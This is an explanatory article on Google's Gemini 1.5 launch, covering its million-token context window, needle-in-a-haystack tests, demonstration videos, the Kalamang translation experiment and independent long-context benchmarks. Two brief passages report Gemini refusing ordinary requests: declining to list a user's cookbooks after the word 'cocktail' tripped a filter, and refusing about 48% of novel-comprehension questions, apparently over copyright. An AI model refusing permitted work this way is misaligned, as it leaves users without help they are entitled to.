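Hassabis's laboratory supplied the technology behind the chatbot, but he did not have the control he wanted. In early March he tried to lift his team's spirits after a difficult few weeks, according to Victor's *Google’s Demis Hassabis Chafes Under New AI Push*. Two years later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis had demanded and won more control after the image failure. Constantin gives this as part of one of two competing explanations for why Hassabis stepped back in August 2026. The claim fits Victor's account of his frustration, but Google has not confirmed it.

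It is unclear how the image generator's failure affected Kavukcuoglu's duties. Two people told Cai (2026), for *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that Hassabis handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. If so, Kavukcuoglu may already have been doing much of that work when the image generator failed. Five people said he had taken over model development more than a year before August 2026, which means by mid-2025. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says only that oversight of Gemini shifted to him over time.

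None of these accounts connects Kavukcuoglu's growing role to the image generator's failure. If Hassabis did gain control over Gemini in 2024, he seems to have handed much of it to Kavukcuoglu within a year or so. That may have been a delayed result of the failure, but it could equally have resulted from Hassabis's greater interest in science or Google's wish to put Gemini into more products.

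## Gemini 1.5 and the million-token context window

Google announced Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024, a week after it released Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The first model in the new series was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model. Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *Our next-generation model* that it performed about as well as Ultra and used less computing power. The model could take in up to a million tokens at once, compared with 32,000 for Gemini 1.0.

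At first, only developers and business customers who signed up for a limited preview could use the full window. The preview was free but slow. Google planned to make 128,000 tokens the standard size and to charge more for larger windows. In May it introduced Gemini 1.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper model that also had a million-token window, and announced a two-million-token window for Pro with a waiting list. On 27 June, Google gave all developers access to the two-million-token window (Kilpatrick, Basu Mallick and Kofman, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro 2M context window, code execution capabilities*).

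### What fits in a million tokens

Google equated a million tokens with more than 700,000 words, an hour of video, 11 hours of audio or more than 30,000 lines of code. In one demonstration, it used a 402-page transcript that came to almost 330,000 tokens. At that rate, the new window would hold about 1,200 pages, and Gemini 1.0's would have held 39. Until then, the largest window on the market was 200,000 tokens, in Anthropic's Claude 2.1.

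The figure for code is only a rough guide. Google's conversion implies about 33 tokens per line, but *Problem solving across 100,633 lines of code* (2024), Google's description of another demonstration, gives the size of that code as 816,511 tokens, or about eight per line. The window could therefore hold from 30,000 to more than 120,000 lines, depending on the number of tokens per line.

The model received an hour of video only as still frames, as with Gemini 1.0, and Google's software left out the sound, as Konzelmann and Gworek explained in *Gemini 1.5* (2024). In *The killer app of Gemini Pro 1.5 is video*, Willison (2024) compared the token counts of his own clips with that of a single picture and concluded that the model received one frame per second, at about 258 tokens each. At that rate, Gemini 1.0's window could hold about two minutes of video.

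### What Google disclosed about the design

Gemini 1.5 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary Transformer, every token passes through the whole network. Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model instead contain many smaller networks, called experts, and the model learns to send each token to only a few of them. The full network can therefore be very large while each token needs only a modest amount of computation. Google researchers had developed the technique over several years, and Dean recalled in the 2026 conversation edited by The Transcript Desk that one aim of Pathways had been to build a large model using only some of its parts at a time.

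Mixture of experts helps to explain why 1.5 Pro needed less compute to run than Ultra, but not how it could handle much longer inputs. A standard Transformer compares each token with the ones before it, so an input 31 times longer requires nearly a thousand times as many comparisons, and using fewer experts per token doesn't reduce that number.

Google did not explain how it extended the context window to a million tokens. In *What is a long context window?* (Gartenberg, 2024), members of the team recalled that they had planned for 128,000 tokens until Nikolay Savinov, one of the research leads, suggested a million. A series of breakthroughs took them to 512,000, then to a million and finally to 10 million in internal tests, but they didn't describe any of them. AI Explained's *Gemini 1.5 and The Biggest Night in AI* (2024), a video by a commentator who had read all 58 pages of the technical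 report, noted that Google had trained the model across several data centres with much less computing power than it had used for Ultra. The report gave no exact figure for the computing power and few details of the training data.

Outsiders had to guess how Google had extended the context window. AI Explained suspected that Google had built on a recent mixture-of-experts model from Mistral, which could find a password hidden anywhere in 32,000 tokens. Stratechery's *Gemini 1.5 and Google’s Nature* suggested Ring Attention, a method that splits a long input among many chips, which pass their intermediate results to one another. Stratechery's guess is more persuasive because it addresses the computing resources needed to compare tokens. It also fits Savinov's remark that 10 million tokens came close to the thermal limit of Google's chips. Google has not confirmed either guess.

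### The needle tests

For the text version of the needle test, Google's engineers hid a sentence giving a city's "magic number" among essays by the investor Paul Graham. Hassabis wrote in the announcement that 1.5 Pro found the hidden text 99% of the time in inputs of up to a million tokens. The engineers also tested inputs far longer than the window they were offering, up to 10 million tokens of text, 22 hours of audio and three hours of video. AI Explained counted only five missed facts in the charts.

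These tests were easier than their length suggests. A city's magic number stands out in an essay about start-ups. *Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the needle in the video test was a line of text that the engineers laid over one frame. The model had to read the words, but it didn't have to recognise an object or follow an event. Google also tried only one such needle.

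Recall fell to roughly 60% to 80% when the engineers hid 100 needles in the same text, which was well ahead of GPT-4 Turbo but far below 99%. Many practical jobs, such as finding every clause in a set of contracts that mentions a penalty, resemble this harder version. The Gemini team acknowledged that retrieval is not reasoning, and called for harder tests that require a model to combine scattered facts or resolve contradictions.

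Another experiment in the report is better evidence that 1.5 Pro used its whole input. The engineers measured how well the model predicted the next token as they gave it more of a long document or body of code. Its predictions kept improving up to a million tokens of documents and 10 million of code, while Gemini 1.0 Pro's eventually got worse. The team thought that repeated blocks of code might explain some of the gain for the longest inputs.

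### The demonstrations

Google released three demonstration videos with the announcement. In the first, a user uploaded the 402-page transcript of the Apollo 11 mission and asked for three comic moments. The model returned three quotations, including the astronaut Michael Collins's "I'll bet you a cup of coffee on it", which the narrator then located in the transcript. The user also supplied a drawing and asked which moment it showed. The model's answer was Neil Armstrong's first steps on the Moon.

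The second video used *Sherlock Jr.*, a 44-minute silent Buster Keaton film from 1924. When asked about a piece of paper that someone takes from a pocket, the model identified it as a pawn ticket, read the details on it and gave the correct timestamp, 12:01. It also found a scene from a rough line drawing. In the third video, the model searched the 100,633 lines of example code for 3D graphics and picked out three examples that would help someone learn character animation. It then wrote code that added a slider to control the speed of one animation.

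Google labeled the Gemini 1.5 demonstrations much more clearly than December's hands-on video. *Multimodal Prompting with a 44-minute Movie* (2024) describes the film demonstration as a continuous recording of a live interaction, shortened, with response times shown. The narrator of the Apollo and film videos explained that the screen recording was sped up and that an on-screen timer showed the actual length of each wait. Google described the code video as a single continuous interaction and captioned the short clips on its developer blog as sped up.

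Although the examples were recorded live, Vinyals implied at a press briefing that Google may have chosen them over less successful attempts (Kahn, 2024, *Google unveils a more capable Gemini Pro AI*). He also said that 1.5 Pro invented information about as often as earlier Gemini models, but gave no rate. The transcript and the film had been public for decades, so the model may have learned something about both in training. It could have known from training that a pawn ticket matters to the plot of *Sherlock Jr.*, but it is much less likely to have known that the ticket appears at 12:01.

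### The Kalamang experiment

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, so 1.5 Pro had probably seen little of it in training. A benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book tests whether a model can learn to translate Kalamang from a 500-page grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Google's engineers put this material, about 250,000 tokens, into 1.5 Pro's prompt and asked it to translate new sentences. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training.

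Hassabis wrote that the model translated from English about as well as a person who had learned from the same content. Dean reported a score of 58.3 on chrF, which measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. The human learner had scored 57.0 and the best earlier model 45.8.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested the natural conclusion that Gemini had learned the rules in a grammar book. They split the book into two parts. One part, less than a fifth of the text, held the Kalamang sentences, phrases and words that the book translates into English. The other held the grammatical explanations. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash each part separately and then the whole book, and scored its translations with chrF++, a version of chrF that also accounts for word order.

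| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Translated sentences with word-by-word notes | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the book's translated examples. For translation into English, the examples alone worked slightly better than the whole book. Into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers set out the example sentences more clearly, with a note on each word. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed the differences between prompts to how many of the test's words each prompt contained. They also trained a small translation model on the example sentences, which took about an hour on one chip. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost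 the same as Flash with the whole book, but was clearly worse into English.

Aycock and colleagues also criticised the comparison with a human learner. The test sets contained only 50 short, easy examples each, and Google had asked the learner, who wasn't fluent, to rate the model's translations alongside their own.

The researchers used Flash because Pro was too expensive, so Pro may have got more from the explanations. They also found that grammar could help with tasks other than translation. Adding a summary of Kalamang's main grammatical features to the translated examples helped Flash tell a correct sentence from a scrambled one. But Gemini learned to translate more like someone using a phrasebook than someone taking a grammar lesson. The result was still impressive, because the model learned from a few thousand examples that it first saw in its prompt.

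### Early users and independent tests

Willison was astonished by what 1.5 Pro could do with video. He filmed one of his bookshelves for seven seconds, panning quickly, and the model listed about as many of the books as he could have identified himself, including one almost entirely hidden behind a squirrel, though it also invented a title. When he filmed his cookbooks, the model refused to list them, apparently because the word "cocktail" had triggered a safety filter, but it complied when he told it to go on.

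Stratechery saw a commercial advantage in a context window large enough for companies to upload their files directly. To have a model answer questions about their documents, they usually had to build a retrieval system, which searches the documents first and passes on only the relevant extracts. The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, got poor results when it asked the model for a detailed summary of a Russian television news clip. The model missed most of the stories on the first attempt and made several up on the second. Its time codes drifted by tens of seconds within the first minute.

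Researchers then designed tests that a simple search couldn't solve. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) used 1,001 pairs of claims about recent novels, written by people who had read them. Each pair contained one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The model received the whole book and judged one claim at a time. It scored only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. Nearly all of the 67 books were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

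Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 48.1%. OpenAI's GPT-4o led with 55.8%, although its smaller context window limited it to the shorter books. On the 354 pairs that all the commercial models had judged, GPT-4o led by slightly more, 58.2% to 48.3%. Human readers correctly judged 97.4% of the claims in a sample, an easier measure because it counted each claim separately. Gemini refused to answer in about 48% of cases, probably because of copyright, so its score covers only about half the set.

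The average novel was 127,000 tokens long, and the longest 336,000, so Gemini was performing poorly on inputs that filled only a fraction of its context window. It had scored 94.4% on a set of artificial tests of similar length, mostly variations on the needle test. Karpinska and colleagues found that models averaged 59.8% on pairs that a sentence or two could settle, but 41.6% on those that required the whole book. Their results also complicate Stratechery's argument. GPT-4o scored 51.0% on the shared pairs when it received only 50 extracts chosen by a simple search program, which was higher than Gemini's score with the entire book. But GPT-4o did better still with the entire book, so the long input was useful to a model that could reason about it.

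Wu and colleagues ran a similar test with photographs, mixing one or more relevant pictures with many irrelevant ones and asking questions such as whether there was a dog in the picture with the truck. The answers were yes or no, so guessing would earn 50%. When the answer depended on two or three pictures, 1.5 Pro's accuracy stayed above 65% and fell by only about five points as the set grew from five pictures to 100. GPT-4o did much worse. Gemini was the steadiest of the models but not very accurate, and it did better when the relevant picture came early in the set. By Willison's count, 100 pictures come to only about 26,000 tokens, which would have fitted into Gemini 1.0's window.

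### Long context since 2024

Google's context windows hardly grew in the year after June 2024. Gemini 2.0 Pro had two million tokens in February 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro started with one million that March. But Google did find a way to fit more video into the same space. By processing each frame at lower resolution, Gemini 2.5 Pro could fit about six hours of video into two million tokens with almost no loss of accuracy on one benchmark, according to Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*.

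Finding one item among several similar ones remained difficult. In the MRCR test, a model is given a long conversation containing nearly identical requests and has to reproduce the answer to a particular one. In mid-2025, Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* listed scores for five models, with eight similar items in each conversation. The best average at 128,000 tokens was 58.0%, and the best score at a million tokens was 21.0%. These scores are probably out of date, but no comparable ones were found for 2026 models. In the May 2026 conversation, Vinyals still listed memory systems, continual learning and better hardware among the things a model would need to work on its own for 30 days.

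### Kavukcuoglu's statements on long context

No statement by Kavukcuoglu on long context from 2023 or 2024 has turned up. His first known statements on it are in product announcements made a year after Gemini 1.5. Google (2025) introduced Gemini 2.0 Pro in a February post that praised its two-million-token window for letting it analyse vast amounts of information. Thurrott's *Google Gemini 2.0 is Now Generally Available* identifies Kavukcuoglu as the post's author. The next month, Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, named native multimodality and a long context window as "what makes Gemini models great". He was promoting a new model, but these two features had also been the main selling points of the 1.0 and 1.5 launches. That May, Savinov, rather than Kavukcuoglu, was the guest on a Google podcast episode about long context.

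According to The Transcript Desk, Kavukcuoglu complained in the 2026 conversation that today's mixture-of-experts models all have very similar structures, and said he had expected something more organic by now. But the remark was probably Dean's, since Kavukcuoglu later credits Dean with having long wanted a more flexible design.

According to the transcript, Kavukcuoglu also looked forward to models that improve through experience without any change to their weights, perhaps by updating a store of knowledge. He said that examples of this already worked, but not yet well enough for everyone to want to turn it on. This would remove a limitation that Vinyals had described to reporters in February 2024, when he said that someone who gave 1.5 Pro a dictionary of an obscure language would have to supply it again a month later. Kavukcuoglu didn't, however, present it as a claim about context length.
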